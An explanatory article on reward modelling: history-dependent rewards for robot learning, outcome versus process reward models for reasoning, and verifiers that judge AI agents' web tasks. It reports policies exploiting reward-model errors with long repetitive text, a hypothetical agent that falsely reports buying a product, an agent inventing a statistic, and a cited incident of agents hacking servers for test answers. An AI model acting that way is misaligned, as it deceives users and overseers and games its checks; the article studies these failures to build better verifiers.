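Early and colleagues attribute the advantage over the true reward to errors in the learned reward that happened to help. The learned reward was higher in the upper half of the hover zone, where the craft is less likely to drop out. It was also slightly positive between the pad and the zone, which may have guided the craft upwards.

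### What the learned memories contained

The memory has only two numbers, so Early and colleagues could plot it as a point and colour it by the true hidden information. In the skip-connection model, the points for the key task form separate regions with and without the key, with a further split by the agent's starting position. For Timer, the points lie along a curve in order of time, with fewer points around step 50, when the treasure's value changes sign. For Charger, a point's position shows the charge level.

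The researchers also tested the memory on handwritten trajectories. On the key task, the model responded correctly when the agent fetched the key and then went to the treasure, and when the agent passed through the treasure zone before fetching the key and returning. But when the agent went straight to the treasure and stayed there, the memory drifted from the "no key" region into the "key" region, and the model began to treat the agent as if it had collected the key.

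Early and colleagues suspect that their method of selecting data caused this error. They made sure that many training trajectories reached the treasure with the key, but didn't do the same for trajectories that reached it without the key. As a result, when the agent stayed in the treasure zone for a long time in the training data, it nearly always had the key. This coverage failure matters because a policy could collect unearned reward by waiting at the treasure. Plots of ordinary trajectories would not have revealed the error, which is one of several limits on explaining a reward model by inspecting it.

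To imitate errors in human ratings, Early and colleagues randomly swapped labels between trajectories in the four navigation tasks. The skip-connection model still did better than the per-step network trained on perfect labels until at least 30% of the labels were swapped, except on step rewards in Timer. However, random swaps don't imitate consistent bias. They left tests with comparisons, fewer labels and real people to later work.

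### Preference Transformer

Kim and colleagues trained their history-dependent model, Preference Transformer, on people's comparisons. It has no running memory. It uses attention, a mechanism that combines information from many steps by giving each a learned weight, so every earlier step in the segment remains available. It scores a segment as follows:

1. The network turns each state and action into a vector and adds a code for its position in the segment.
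2. A causal transformer processes the vectors. "Causal" means that its output for step t, written x_t, can use steps 1 to t but nothing later.
3. From each x_t, the network calculates a reward r_t and two vectors, q_t and k_t. The reward depends on the history because x_t does.
4. For each step i, the network compares q_i with the k vector of every step in the segment and converts the results into shares that add up to 1. The average share that step t receives is its importance weight, w_t.
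5. The segment's score is the weighted sum of its rewards, which goes into the Bradley-Terry formula.

As an equation, the fourth step is:

w_t = (1/H) Σ_i [ exp(q_i · k_t) / Σ_j exp(q_i · k_j) ]

For example, in a two-step segment, the comparisons for step 1 might give shares of 0.2 and 0.8, and those for step 2 shares of 0.4 and 0.6. The weights are then 0.3 and 0.7. This attention is bidirectional, so it compares each step with earlier and later ones. The weights add up to 1, so equal weights turn the score into an average.

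### Results with human labels

Kim and colleagues compared three reward models on simulated robots. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot finds its way through a maze. In the locomotion tasks, a one-legged Hopper or a two-legged Walker moves forward. In Robosuite, a robot arm lifts a cube or moves a can into a bin.

The researchers labelled between 100 and 1,000 pairs of three-second clips for each dataset themselves. They then used the implicit Q-learning algorithm to train policies on fixed recordings of behaviour. In the table, scores for AntMaze and locomotion run from 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert one, and Robosuite scores are success rates in per cent.

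| Domain | Benchmark's own reward | Markov reward | Recurrent model | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 58.79 | 20.16 | 24.29 | 49.35 |
| Locomotion | 84.37 | 62.43 | 70.98 | 83.72 |
| Robosuite | 78.56 | 72.81 | 68.69 | 74.66 |

Preference Transformer had the best average among the learned rewards in each domain, and its lead was by far the largest in AntMaze. The recurrent model, a version of the skip-connection model adapted to comparisons, scored below the Markov reward on Robosuite, so access to history doesn't guarantee better training. The policy in these tests received only the current state, not the learned memory it would also receive in the original recurrent design.

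The AntMaze result is not clear evidence that people's judgements depend on history, because Preference Transformer also outscored the Markov model there when the labels did not come from people. In that experiment, the researchers used labels from a program that always preferred the segment with the higher sum of the benchmark's own rewards. A per-step sum can represent those preferences exactly, but the Markov model scored only 26.31, while Preference Transformer scored 50.00. Much of the gap must therefore come from how easily each model learns a useful reward, or how well that reward guides training. Kim and colleagues suggest that historical information produces a better-shaped reward.

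In locomotion, human labels still lowered the Markov model's score, from 79.60 with the program's labels to 62.43, while Preference Transformer's score rose from 80.10 to 83.72. People and the program often disagreed. For instance, when one robot had fallen over but was closer to the goal than an upright one, the program picked the fallen robot, whereas people were instructed to mark it down.

A test with Hopper gives more direct evidence that using history helps. An agent trained with Preference Transformer on 300 human comparisons learned to do two backflips in a single jump, which requires keeping track of the number of rotations. An agent trained with a Markov reward failed to learn this.

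Kim and colleagues also plotted the rewards and weights for one successful and one failed AntMaze segment. The reward rose as the robot approached the goal and stayed low while it struggled in a corner. The weight peaked at different moments, such as when the robot turned towards the goal and when it flipped over.

### Training a policy without the weights

The importance weights help the model fit people's choices, but policy training doesn't use them. For each recorded step, Kim and colleagues give the model the most recent steps, take the reward r_t for the latest one, and discard its weight. The policy therefore maximises a different quantity from the one used to predict those choices.

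The difference can reverse a preference. Suppose segment A has three good steps with a reward of 1 each, then a fall with a reward of −1. The fall has a weight of 0.7, and the other steps have weights of 0.1 each. Segment B has four mediocre steps, each with a reward of 0.2 and a weight of 0.25.

| Segment | Weighted score, used to predict preferences | Plain sum, used to train the policy |
|---|---|---|
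| A, ending in a fall | −0.4 | 2.0 |
| B, mediocre throughout | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The model predicts that people prefer B, but its step rewards push the policy towards A.

An agent acting in real time can't easily use the weights, because they depend on later steps. Recorded trajectories include those steps, but each step belongs to many overlapping segments and could have a different weight in each. The published scores suggest that the loss from dropping the weights is often tolerable, since Preference Transformer nearly matched the benchmark's own reward in locomotion. They don't show how large the loss is, because the recurrent baseline, which has no weights, also differs in architecture. Kim and colleagues propose using the weights to choose more informative comparisons or to adjust the policy's training updates.

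According to the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Verma and Metcalf also weight the steps of a trajectory, but they take the weights from the attention of a transformer that models how the environment changes from step to step. A step then gets more weight if it helps predict what happens in the environment, even if the preference labels don't show its importance.

The policy in the main experiments also lacked the history on which its rewards depended. When Kim and colleagues added some history to the policy's input, Preference Transformer's average fell from 49.35 to 37.79 in AntMaze and from 83.72 to 76.91 in locomotion. They attribute the fall to a training algorithm whose settings suited policies without history. This doesn't contradict the results of Early and colleagues, because the added history was only the predicted reward from the previous step, which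 is a poor substitute for a learned memory. A robot's current state also usually contains most of what it needs to choose its next movement, whereas the current state in the key task lacks the fact that determines which way to go.

### Composite delayed rewards

*Beyond Simple Sum of Delayed Rewards* (Tang, Cai and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar weighted sum to numerical labels. The agent receives one number for each stretch of 5 to 500 steps, and that number need not be the sum of the rewards in the stretch. The reward model, CoDeTr, uses a causal transformer to calculate history-dependent rewards and bidirectional attention to calculate their weights. It learns by minimising the squared error between its weighted sum and the number received. Training alternates between the reward model and the policy, so the reward model keeps learning from new behaviour.

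The researchers hid the ordinary step rewards of simulated control tasks and combined them in four ways. The table gives normalised scores for a four-legged robot over three runs, with delays of 25 to 200 steps. The comparison method is an earlier transformer that assumes the step rewards are summed with equal weight.

| How the label combines step rewards | Equal-sum transformer | CoDeTr |
|---|---|---|
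| Plain sum | 0.570 | 0.549 |
| Sum of squared rewards, keeping their signs | 0.282 | 0.391 |
| Square of the sum, keeping its sign | 0.089 | 0.199 |
| Weighted towards the highest rewards | 0.467 | 0.532 |

When the label was the plain sum, CoDeTr gained nothing from its extra flexibility but lost little. The square of the sum is a good test of history, because a step's contribution depends on the total so far. If two steps earn 1 and 2, the second raises the label from 1 to 9. The sum of squares is a weaker test, because each squared reward depends only on its own step. A per-step sum can represent that label exactly, so CoDeTr's advantage there must have another cause.

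The learned weights matched how the labels were made. For labels that were a plain sum of rewards, the weights stayed near 1, which means equal weighting in this version of the formula. They peaked at the moments with the highest rewards when the label favoured those. Tang and colleagues found that policies became harder to train as the delay grew, because each label covered more actions. They used no human labels, so the results show that the model can recover known rules for combining rewards, but not that people follow any of these rules.

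### Later comparisons with Markov rewards

Two later papers cast doubt on the size of Preference Transformer's lead. *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) reused Preference Transformer's human labels to train a Markov reward model with more careful tuning. It also trained on random subsections of the labelled segments, a technique it describes as unsuitable for history-dependent models. It took Preference Transformer's scores from the original paper.

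*Uni-RLHF* (2024) collected new labels from about 100 crowd workers with no background in reinforcement learning or robotics, and trained both a Markov model and a transformer based on Preference Transformer. The table compares average scores on the datasets the papers share, all with implicit Q-learning. "Retuned" refers to the Markov model in *Inverse Preference Learning*, and "crowd" refers to the new labels in *Uni-RLHF*.

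| Tasks | Markov, original | Transformer, original | Markov, retuned | Markov, crowd | Transformer, crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four AntMaze datasets | 20.2 | 49.4 | Not tested | 51.7 | 51.1 |
| Four Hopper and Walker datasets | 62.4 | 83.7 | 87.8 | 89.5 | 74.9 |
| Four Robosuite datasets | 72.8 | 74.7 | 79.7 | Not tested | Not tested |

In AntMaze, the transformer scored about the same in both studies, while the Markov model's score rose from 20 to 52. The original gap was therefore due as much to an unusually weak Markov result as to a strong transformer result.

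Results on one Hopper dataset, recorded from a partly trained policy, show how unstable these comparisons are. In the original paper, the Markov model scored 11.6 and the transformer 84.5, but with crowd labels, the Markov model scored 87.1 and the transformer 22.7. The labels, tuning and number of runs all differed, so the cause of the reversal is unclear, but a reward model's architecture alone can't explain it.

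The transformer did better with other training algorithms. *Uni-RLHF* tested three algorithms in three domains, and the transformer had a higher average than the Markov model in eight of nine combinations. With one of the algorithms, TD3BC, its locomotion average was 71.8, against 51.9 for the Markov model. The researchers conclude that the transformer is more stable and better on average, especially when the benchmark's own reward is sparse. However, each result comes from only three runs. With implicit Q-learning, the most consistent of the three algorithms, the AntMaze averages were almost equal at 56.1 and 55.9.

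The Markov model probably succeeds partly because much of what labellers care about in these tasks is visible at a single moment. For example, a robot's current pose and velocity show whether it has flipped over or is moving the wrong way, so a per-step score can penalise either.

### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Recent successors focus on noisy and conflicting labels. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps history-dependent rewards but trains four versions of the final scoring stage, called experts, to capture different standards of judgement. A small network takes the whole segment as input and sets the weight of each expert. The reward for each step is the weighted mixture of the experts' rewards, and the segment's score is the unweighted sum of the step rewards.

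This design has no importance weights for individual steps. Policy training applies the same mixture to a sliding window of recent steps, so the reward the policy receives is closer to the quantity fitted to the labels than it is in Preference Transformer.

Yuan and colleagues tested their reward model on locomotion, AntMaze and robot-arm tasks with human labels, including the crowd labels from Uni-RLHF. It had the highest average score in all three domains, ahead of a Markov model and PrefMMT, an earlier history-dependent transformer, but no method was best on every task. In locomotion data from partly trained policies, per-step models levelled off at lower scores, which the researchers explain by noting that a burst of speed can look good at the time and still lead to a fall. Both their model and PrefMMT use history, and the two are identical when theirs has a single expert, so its advantage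 comes from using several standards of judgement.

*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) also processes behaviour with a transformer, but it learns by contrasting examples instead of training an explicit reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula. Across six tasks and four rates of labelling error, it outperformed Preference Transformer by a statistically significant margin. Both methods use a transformer, so the result suggests that the training method can matter as much as access to history.

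*VLP* (2025) scores a whole attempt at once. Its model takes a video of a robot's trajectory and a written instruction, and returns one preference score for the video. The other models in this section do not have the task instruction in their context.

Other papers keep the standard design. *PrefO2O* (October 2026) still defines a segment's score as the sum of rewards for single state-action pairs. The later comparisons give little reason to expect this choice to hurt performance much in robot tasks where the current state shows most of what labellers care about.

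## Scoring whole answers and scoring reasoning steps in language models

Developers build reward models for text from language models, which process a passage from its first word onwards, so these reward models can already use the history. For a robot's reward model to do the same, its designer has to add a memory or an attention mechanism.

### One score at the last token

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called a hidden state, that depends on that token and all the tokens before it. Normally, another layer uses the hidden state to predict the next token. Lambert's *Reward Modeling* describes how developers convert such a model into a reward model. They add a small layer that turns a hidden state into one number and apply it at the last token, often an end-of-text marker. The hidden state there can reflect the whole prompt and answer, so the number is a score for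 the complete trajectory.

Training applies the Bradley-Terry formula to pairs of answers to the same prompt, using a single score for each whole answer instead of the summed return. The reward model does not score individual sentences or steps.

The history is also part of the state. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, use the standard definition, in which the state is the question plus all the reasoning so far and the action is the next reasoning step. A reward for one state and action is then Markov in form, although it can depend on anything written earlier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a process reward as a sum of this kind:

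R = Σ r_t(x, z_1, …, z_t)

Here x is the prompt and z_t is reasoning step t. The limitation shown by the two-step proof doesn't apply to this sum, because every term takes the whole prefix as input. In the key task, the second term could be 1 after "key, treasure" and 0 after any other sequence. The number of possible histories is still enormous, but a language model doesn't need a separate entry for each because it can give similar scores to texts that mean the same thing.

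Hidden state remains a problem when the text leaves out something that matters. For example, if a language model writes that a data file has no missing values, the text alone doesn't show whether this is true.

### Outcome and process reward models

When answers are right or wrong, developers can train on correctness instead of preferences. The table compares the three main designs, following Lambert's definitions.

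| Model | Label | Where it gives a score | Loss | Meaning of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference reward model | Which of two answers is better | Last token | Bradley-Terry | Quality relative to other answers to the same prompt |
| Outcome reward model | Whether the final answer is correct | Every token | Cross-entropy against the answer's label | Probability that the final answer is correct |
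| Process reward model | Whether each step is correct | End of each step | Cross-entropy against the step's label | Probability that the step is correct, given the prompt and earlier steps |

Cross-entropy is the same negative-logarithm penalty used in training on comparisons, applied to the probability that the model gave to the true label. Usage varies, and many researchers use "outcome reward model" for any model that judges whether a finished answer is correct, even if it gives only one score.

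Suppose a language model has to count the pens in three boxes of four, plus five loose pens. It calculates 3 × 4 = 12, then 12 + 5 = 18, then corrects the total to 17. Because the final total is right, an outcome reward model trains on the label "correct" even at the token 18, while a process reward model trains on "incorrect" at the second step. Many developers assume that every step after the first error is wrong and end the training example there, so the process reward model never trains on the correction.

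The two scores also use different criteria. A step label marks a true but useless step, such as a restatement of the question, as correct.

Outcome reward models grew out of a 2021 system for checking grade-school maths solutions. Uesato and colleagues introduced the name in 2022, when they compared outcome and process feedback. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two kinds of feedback produced policies with similar final-answer accuracy in that comparison. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) adds that process feedback substantially reduced reasoning errors. Lightman and colleagues then released PRM800K, a set of human labels for the steps in maths solutions, with *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). Their process reward model was better than an outcome reward model at choosing correct solutions.

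Human step labels are expensive, so *AutoPSV* (Lu, Dou and colleagues, 2024) derives them from outcome labels. It trains a model to predict from each partial solution whether the final answer will be correct. If the model's estimate falls by half or more after a step (e.g. from 0.8 to 0.3), that step and all later ones are labelled wrong. In a test on arithmetic errors, this rule identified 90% of the faulty solutions, with a precision of 85%.

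### Combining step scores

A process reward model produces a list of scores, but choosing between two answers requires one score for each. Developers can use the sum, the mean, the minimum or the product of the step scores. These rules can favour different answers:

| Answer | Step scores | Sum | Mean | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Four of 0.90 | 3.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
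| B | Four of 1.00, one of 0.60 | 4.60 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C | Ten of 0.94 | 9.40 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.54 |

The sum and the mean rank C first and A last, and the product reverses that order. The sum favours long answers because each extra step adds a positive number. The mean removes this advantage, but a bad step has little effect on it when there are many good ones. The minimum depends only on the worst step. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that all the earlier ones were, the product is the probability that every step is correct.

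*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) shows how far the sum of the steps' probabilities of being correct can diverge from their product. If each of 100 steps has a 99% chance of being correct, the expected number of correct steps is 99. If errors are independent, the chance that all 100 are correct is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A policy trained to maximise the number of correct steps can therefore score nearly perfectly on that measure while most of its answers contain an error.

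The 37% figure assumes that errors occur independently. If all the errors fell in the same 1% of attempts, 99% of attempts would be free of errors, and if every attempt had exactly one error, no attempt would be. The expected number of correct steps is 99 in all three cases, so it doesn't determine how many answers are free of errors.

The product matches the goal when one error ruins an answer, but it is harder to learn from. If each of H steps succeeds with probability p, the expected number of correct steps is Hp, and the chance that all are correct is p^H. A small improvement in p raises that chance by only p^(H−1) times as much as it raises the expected number. For 100 steps and p = 0.95, that factor is about 0.006. Emadi suggests starting with the sum and shifting weight to the product as the policy improves.

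The rule for combining step scores sometimes matters little. When Lee and colleagues used step scores to choose among several answers to a question, the minimum, mean, product and last score gave nearly the same accuracy, with the minimum slightly ahead. A serious error probably lowers all four. The rule matters more during policy training, because the policy can change its answers to exploit whichever rule is used.

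### Conditional Reward Modeling

Zhang and colleagues' method, Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM), builds the product into the reward model. At each step, the model estimates h(t), the probability that the reasoning goes wrong at step t if it was sound until then. "Going wrong" here means reaching a point from which the attempt can no longer produce the correct answer. The probability that the reasoning is still sound after step t is

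S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

The reward for a step is log(1 − h(t)). Logarithms turn products into sums, so the rewards add up to the logarithm of S at the last step, which is the estimated probability that the final answer is correct. For example:

| Step | h(t) | Reward | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.11 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −0.22 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.6 | −0.92 | 0.29 |

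If the final answer is correct, training raises the last S. If the answer is wrong, training lowers the last S and raises the probability that the first error occurred at the labelled step. If the labelled step is step 3, for example, that probability is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 0.43.

Zhang and colleagues criticise ordinary process reward models for treating steps in isolation. The labels and the loss do treat each step as a separate prediction, but the models also receive the earlier steps as input. CRM differs by using one outcome label to constrain all the step scores together.

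CRM and the competing reward models were trained on the same automatically labelled maths solutions. Both columns of results show accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems. The first is for answers each reward model chose from 128 per question. The second is for a different model after reinforcement learning on each reward.

| Source of the score | Choosing among 128 answers | After policy training |
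|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 44.8% | Not applicable |
| Outcome reward model | 49.2% | Not tested |
| Ordinary process reward model | 54.6% | 71.6% |
| PQM, which ranks steps within an answer | 55.8% | 72.0% |
| CRM | 56.6% | 77.8% |
| Program that checks the final answer | Not applicable | 76.2% |

CRM beat PQM by only four questions when choosing answers, and with eight answers per question it scored slightly below both PQM and the ordinary process reward model. All the methods scored far below the 90.2% that a perfect chooser would have reached.

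CRM's lead was larger after policy training. Under the two competing process rewards, the policy learned to produce long, repetitive text that earned ever higher rewards while its accuracy fell. CRM's rewards are never positive, so adding steps can't raise the total. That can't be the whole explanation, because taking logarithms of the ordinary model's scores, which also makes them zero or negative, gave only 71.4%. Using 1 − h(t) as CRM's reward, without the logarithm, also gave 71.4%.

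On AIME 2024, a harder competition, CRM scored 43.3% and the answer-checking program 30.0%, a difference of four questions out of 30. Adding the program's reward to CRM's raised the MATH500 score to 80.4% but lowered the AIME 2024 score to 33.3%. The results are better evidence that CRM can replace an answer checker in maths than that it clearly outperforms one.

CRM also depends heavily on step labels. Without labels for the first error, its accuracy when choosing among 128 answers was 38.2%, worse than taking the most common answer. Accuracy rose to 47.6% with a tenth of those labels and 55.0% with half. So linking the step scores to the outcome in the formula was not enough to locate errors.

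### Sentence-level rewards from whole-answer labels

Step labels are hard to define for ordinary conversation. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, instead train on preferences between whole answers. Their model scores the answer at the end of each sentence. Each score covers everything written so far, so they define a sentence's reward as the change from the previous score.

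Suppose the score starts at 0 and is 0.5, 1.2 and 0.9 after three sentences. Each sentence's reward is the change in score, so the rewards are 0.5, 0.7 and −0.3. If each reward has a weight of 1, they add up to the last score, 0.9, whatever the earlier scores were. The final-memory model of Early and colleagues has the same weakness. Qiu, Li and colleagues avoid it by giving each sentence a learned weight, based on comparing the text up to that sentence with the complete answer. With weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the total is 0.36, and changing any one of the three scores would change it.

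In one comparison, three reward models were trained on the same 64,000 prompts. One scored each sentence, one scored the whole answer, and one scored every token. On RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model picks the better of two answers, the sentence model averaged 80.7%, the whole-answer model 78.0% and the token model 76.4%. Most of the sentence model's lead over the whole-answer model came from reasoning questions, where it scored 88.9% against 81.8%. The two were almost equal on safety questions.

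Combining sentences using plain scores with equal weights gave 78.1%. Learned weights raised this to 79.8%, and also using the changes between scores gave the full 80.7%.

Qiu, Li and colleagues also trained chatbots on these rewards and had another language model judge the answers. The chatbot trained on sentence rewards beat the one trained on whole-answer scores in 58.5% of comparisons. Adjusting for length reduced this to 51.4%, which suggests that longer answers explain much of the lead. Unlike Preference Transformer, this method keeps the learned weights during policy training, because the answer is complete before the policy is updated.

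### Step rewards in policy training

*VeriGate* describes a trade-off between outcome rewards and process reward models. Outcome rewards from a trustworthy checker are hard to exploit but don't show which steps helped. Process reward models give more frequent feedback, but they can be wrong, and a policy can learn to exploit their errors. One response is to combine both kinds of reward.

*Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents DataPRM, a process reward model for agents that analyse data by writing and running code. DataPRM receives the task, all the earlier steps and its own earlier judgements, and it can run code to check the current step. It scores a sound step as 1, a correctable mistake (such as a wrong column name) as 0.5, and a fatal error as 0. The middle score is there because the researchers found that existing process reward models gave correctable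 mistakes very low scores, even in attempts that later succeeded.

The first experiment used DataPRM to choose among 16 attempts at each problem in DABStep, a data-analysis benchmark. It reached 40.9%, compared with 38.0% for taking the most common answer and 29.1% for a maths process reward model 18 times its size. A version that couldn't run code and had only two possible scores reached 38.9%. Training on data-analysis examples therefore accounts for most of the improvement over the maths model.

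For policy training, the reward was half the outcome and half the mean of the step scores:

reward = 0.5 × outcome + 0.5 × mean step score

If DataPRM's score for the last step disagreed with the known outcome, the researchers replaced that score with the outcome. The trained policy answered 78.73% of questions correctly on DABench and 64.84% on TableBench, two other data-analysis tests. It outperformed a policy trained on outcomes alone.

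Outcome-only training also made the policy's outputs less varied. After 200 training steps, the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its choices, had fallen to about 0.12, and its reward had stopped rising. With the combined reward, entropy stayed near 0.18 and the reward kept rising. The share of questions solved at least once in three attempts rose with the combined reward but not with the outcome reward alone, so the extra variety was useful. The experiment doesn't show how step scores would perform without outcomes, because half of the combined reward came from outcomes.

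Palandye and colleagues tested step rewards on their own, using a small language model with 0.5 billion parameters on grade-school maths problems. The rewards came from a program that compared each calculation with a reference solution, not from a learned model.

| Share of reward from steps | Correct final answers |
|---|---|
| 100% | 63.7% |
| 90% | 61.1% |
| 50% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 49.3% |
| 0% | 53.8% |

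Step rewards produced more correct answers, but the reasoning looked worse. On a sample of 45 questions, 22% of the reasoning from the policy trained on steps alone was logically well formed, compared with 40% for the outcome-only policy. Its solutions also differed in length from the reference by an average of 6.5 steps, compared with 3.6 for the outcome-only policy, despite a penalty for excessive length. The policy given 90% step reward had the highest share of logically well-formed reasoning, at 60%. Step rewards had an advantage in this comparison because they use the full reference solution, while the outcome reward uses only its final number.

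### When whole-answer scoring matches or beats step scoring

Lee and colleagues provide the most detailed recent evidence for whole-answer scoring. They compared outcome and process reward models, and tested both types in single-pass and generative forms. The single-pass models output scores directly, while the generative models write a critique before giving a verdict. The researchers used each model to choose among several answers to the same question.

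In maths, with human step labels, the results agreed with earlier work. The single-pass process model beat the single-pass outcome model. Both generative models did better than either, and the generative outcome model was slightly ahead. For MMLU-Pro, a test covering 14 subjects, a language model supplied the step labels. There, the two single-pass models performed about equally, the generative process model did worse, and the generative outcome model did best.

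Part of the explanation is that answers can recover from mistakes, as in the example with the pens. In ProcessBench, a set of maths solutions whose steps were labelled by humans, 15.3% of the solutions contained a wrong step but reached the correct answer. Process models were especially bad at accepting these. A larger base language model made them worse but improved outcome models. The outcome models' accuracy dropped when the researchers replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions, so these models weren't just recognising correct final answers.

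Longer answers also give a process model more chances to reject a sound solution. If it wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, independently of one another, a correct 10-step answer passes every check about 82% of the time and a correct 50-step answer only 36%. In a related result, Lee and colleagues prove that a process model's expected squared error, measured on the logarithm of its score, grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. For outcome models, they prove a limit that doesn't depend on length, but it assumes the variance of the model's error is bounded, so it doesn't prove that long answers are as easy to judge as short ones. In their tests, however, process models lost much more accuracy than outcome models as answers grew longer.

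The training data also contributed. When the researchers added errors to human step labels, the single-pass process model's accuracy fell sharply. The generative process model withstood this noise, but its training data had another gap in coverage, since it consisted mostly of answers shorter than those the model later had to judge. This was because the researchers kept a written critique only if its verdicts matched the labels at every step up to the first error, a test that critiques of long answers often failed. The filter left 94,156 critiques across the 14 subjects, compared with 171,780 for the outcome version, which needed only one matching verdict.

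CRM's results don't contradict these findings. Zhang and colleagues also trained on MMLU-Pro data and tested five subjects. CRM beat other process models in nearly every comparison, but the test didn't include a whole-answer model. *ContextPRM* (2025) improved step scoring outside maths by training on whether each step follows coherently from the ones before it, instead of on correctness alone. Step scoring's weakness outside maths may therefore depend on what the labels measure. However, *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) still describes inaccurate and inflated step scores on complex or unfamiliar tasks.

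Scoring whole answers can be slow. Lee and colleagues' generative outcome model took about 0.057 seconds per answer, more than 100 times as long as either single-pass model. They recommend single-pass process models for short answers with reliable step labels, and generative outcome models for long answers or a mixture of subjects.

Their tests also count an answer as good if its conclusion is correct, so a model that overlooks a mistake that the answer later corrects is right by that standard. But outcome labels also reward answers whose errors cancel out. *Logical Reasoning with Outcome Reward Models for Test-Time Scaling* (2025) warns that training on such labels can reinforce flawed reasoning. That risk matters more for a proof or a scientific analysis, where people rely on the steps as well as the conclusion.

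## What the scorer sees when it judges an AI agent's work

When a language model solves a maths problem, a reward model can read the whole attempt. But an AI agent that shops online or repairs software changes websites, files and programs, and the reward model can judge those changes only from the evidence it receives. Anything missing from that evidence is hidden state. Researchers usually call a reward model for agents a verifier or a judge.

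### One purchase and five kinds of evidence

Suppose a user asks an agent to find the face wash that a men's magazine rates best and buy it from an online shop. The user has given permission to pay, but the shop asks for a login and the agent has no password. Three attempts all end at the login page:

- In attempt A, the agent finds the right product and reports that it couldn't log in.
- In attempt B, the agent finds the right product and reports that it has placed the order.
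- In attempt C, the agent picks the magazine's runner-up by mistake and reports that it couldn't log in.

The table shows what a careful verifier could conclude from each kind of evidence alone.

| Evidence | Attempt A | Attempt B | Attempt C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final message | Not bought, login needed | Bought | Not bought, login needed |
| Final screen | Stopped at login | Stopped at login | Stopped at login |
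| List of actions | Purchase unclear | Purchase unclear | Purchase unclear |
| All screenshots | Right product, stopped at login | Right product, stopped at login | Wrong product, stopped at login |
| Shop's order records | No order | No order | No order |

The dishonest attempt looks best if the scorer sees only the final message. To catch the lie, the scorer needs the message and either the final screen or the order records. To catch the mistake in attempt C, it needs an early screenshot of the magazine's page. The list of actions is hard to use alone because agents often click at screen coordinates, and "click 128, 453" doesn't show what the agent clicked on.

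The order records are the most direct evidence of the result, and many benchmarks use a program to check such records. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, point out that these programs can't list every acceptable result, stop working when an application changes, and go out of date. For example, the right answer to a question about a company's chief executive changes when the company appoints a new one. They compared a checking program with a language-model judge on about 1,000 trajectories. The two disagreed on 71, and people who rechecked those without knowing which verdict came from the judge agreed with the judge more often than with the program.

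The order records also don't show why there is no order, so attempt A looks the same as one in which the agent did nothing. They don't show how an agent got a good result either. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked other organisations' servers to get the answers to a test.

### Separate scores for the work and the result

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, give each trajectory two scores. Their system, the Universal Verifier, judges agents that carry out tasks on websites. The outcome score is a yes or no answer to whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. The process score measures how well the agent worked in the circumstances, using a rubric, which is a list of criteria worth points:

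process score = points earned / points available on the criteria that apply

The process score penalises only failures the agent could have avoided, such as choosing the wrong product, making claims without evidence or giving up after one failed try. It doesn't penalise the agent for a login page it has no password for, a sold-out product or a closed business. Attempts A, B and C all fail on outcome. A still gets full process credit because its failure was outside the agent's control, while B loses process points for the false report and C for the wrong product. If the agent had bought the right product from another shop, the outcome would normally count as a success.

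Rosset and colleagues estimate that better rubrics alone produced about half of the improvement in their verifier's agreement with people. Early rubrics often included requirements the user never stated. In one task, the agent had to find a concert in Nashville and then songs by its performers. The old rubric also required ticket prices and web links, and the agent earned 5 of 9 points. Without those extra criteria, it earned 5 of 6, or 0.83, above the pass mark of 0.8.

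They also score each criterion independently, so an agent doesn't lose points several times for one mistake. In one task, an agent had to find the net worth of whichever member of two bands had the longest surname. It lost points for choosing Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, but still earned points for correctly looking up Timberlake's net worth. The outcome was a failure because the final answer was wrong.

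### Choosing which screenshots to show

Earlier verifiers receive different parts of the record. The WebVoyager benchmark's verifier receives the agent's final answer and all the screenshots, but not the list of actions. If there are too many screenshots, it receives the last 30 by default. WebJudge receives the list of actions and the screenshots it rates most relevant, but not the final answer. Leaving out the answer prevents a false claim from misleading the verifier, but when the user has asked for information, the verifier most needs to check the answer.

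The Universal Verifier uses all three kinds of evidence, in these main stages:

1. A language model writes the rubric from the task alone. When the same call wrote and scored the rubric, the model tended to choose criteria that the agent had already met.
2. The model scores the rubric using the agent's text and actions, without screenshots.
3. It rates every screenshot for relevance to every criterion and keeps the most relevant few for each. If two are equally relevant, it prefers the later one.
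4. It extracts the evidence from those screenshots and scores the rubric again. If a screenshot contradicts the agent's claim, the screenshot takes precedence.
5. It looks for side effects that the user didn't ask for, such as an item added to the shopping cart during a price comparison.
6. It decides the outcome.

For one typical trajectory with 47 screenshots and three criteria, the verifier selected 10 screenshots and made 65 calls to language models. Selecting screenshots for each criterion makes an early page, such as the magazine's ranking, more likely to reach the final stages. The verifier searches for side effects separately because a rubric written in advance can't cover everything an agent might do.

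Scoring a trajectory both with and without screenshots helps find details the agent invented. In one trajectory, the agent told the user that a research paper reported a 6.2% improvement, but the paper it had opened reported 2.8%.

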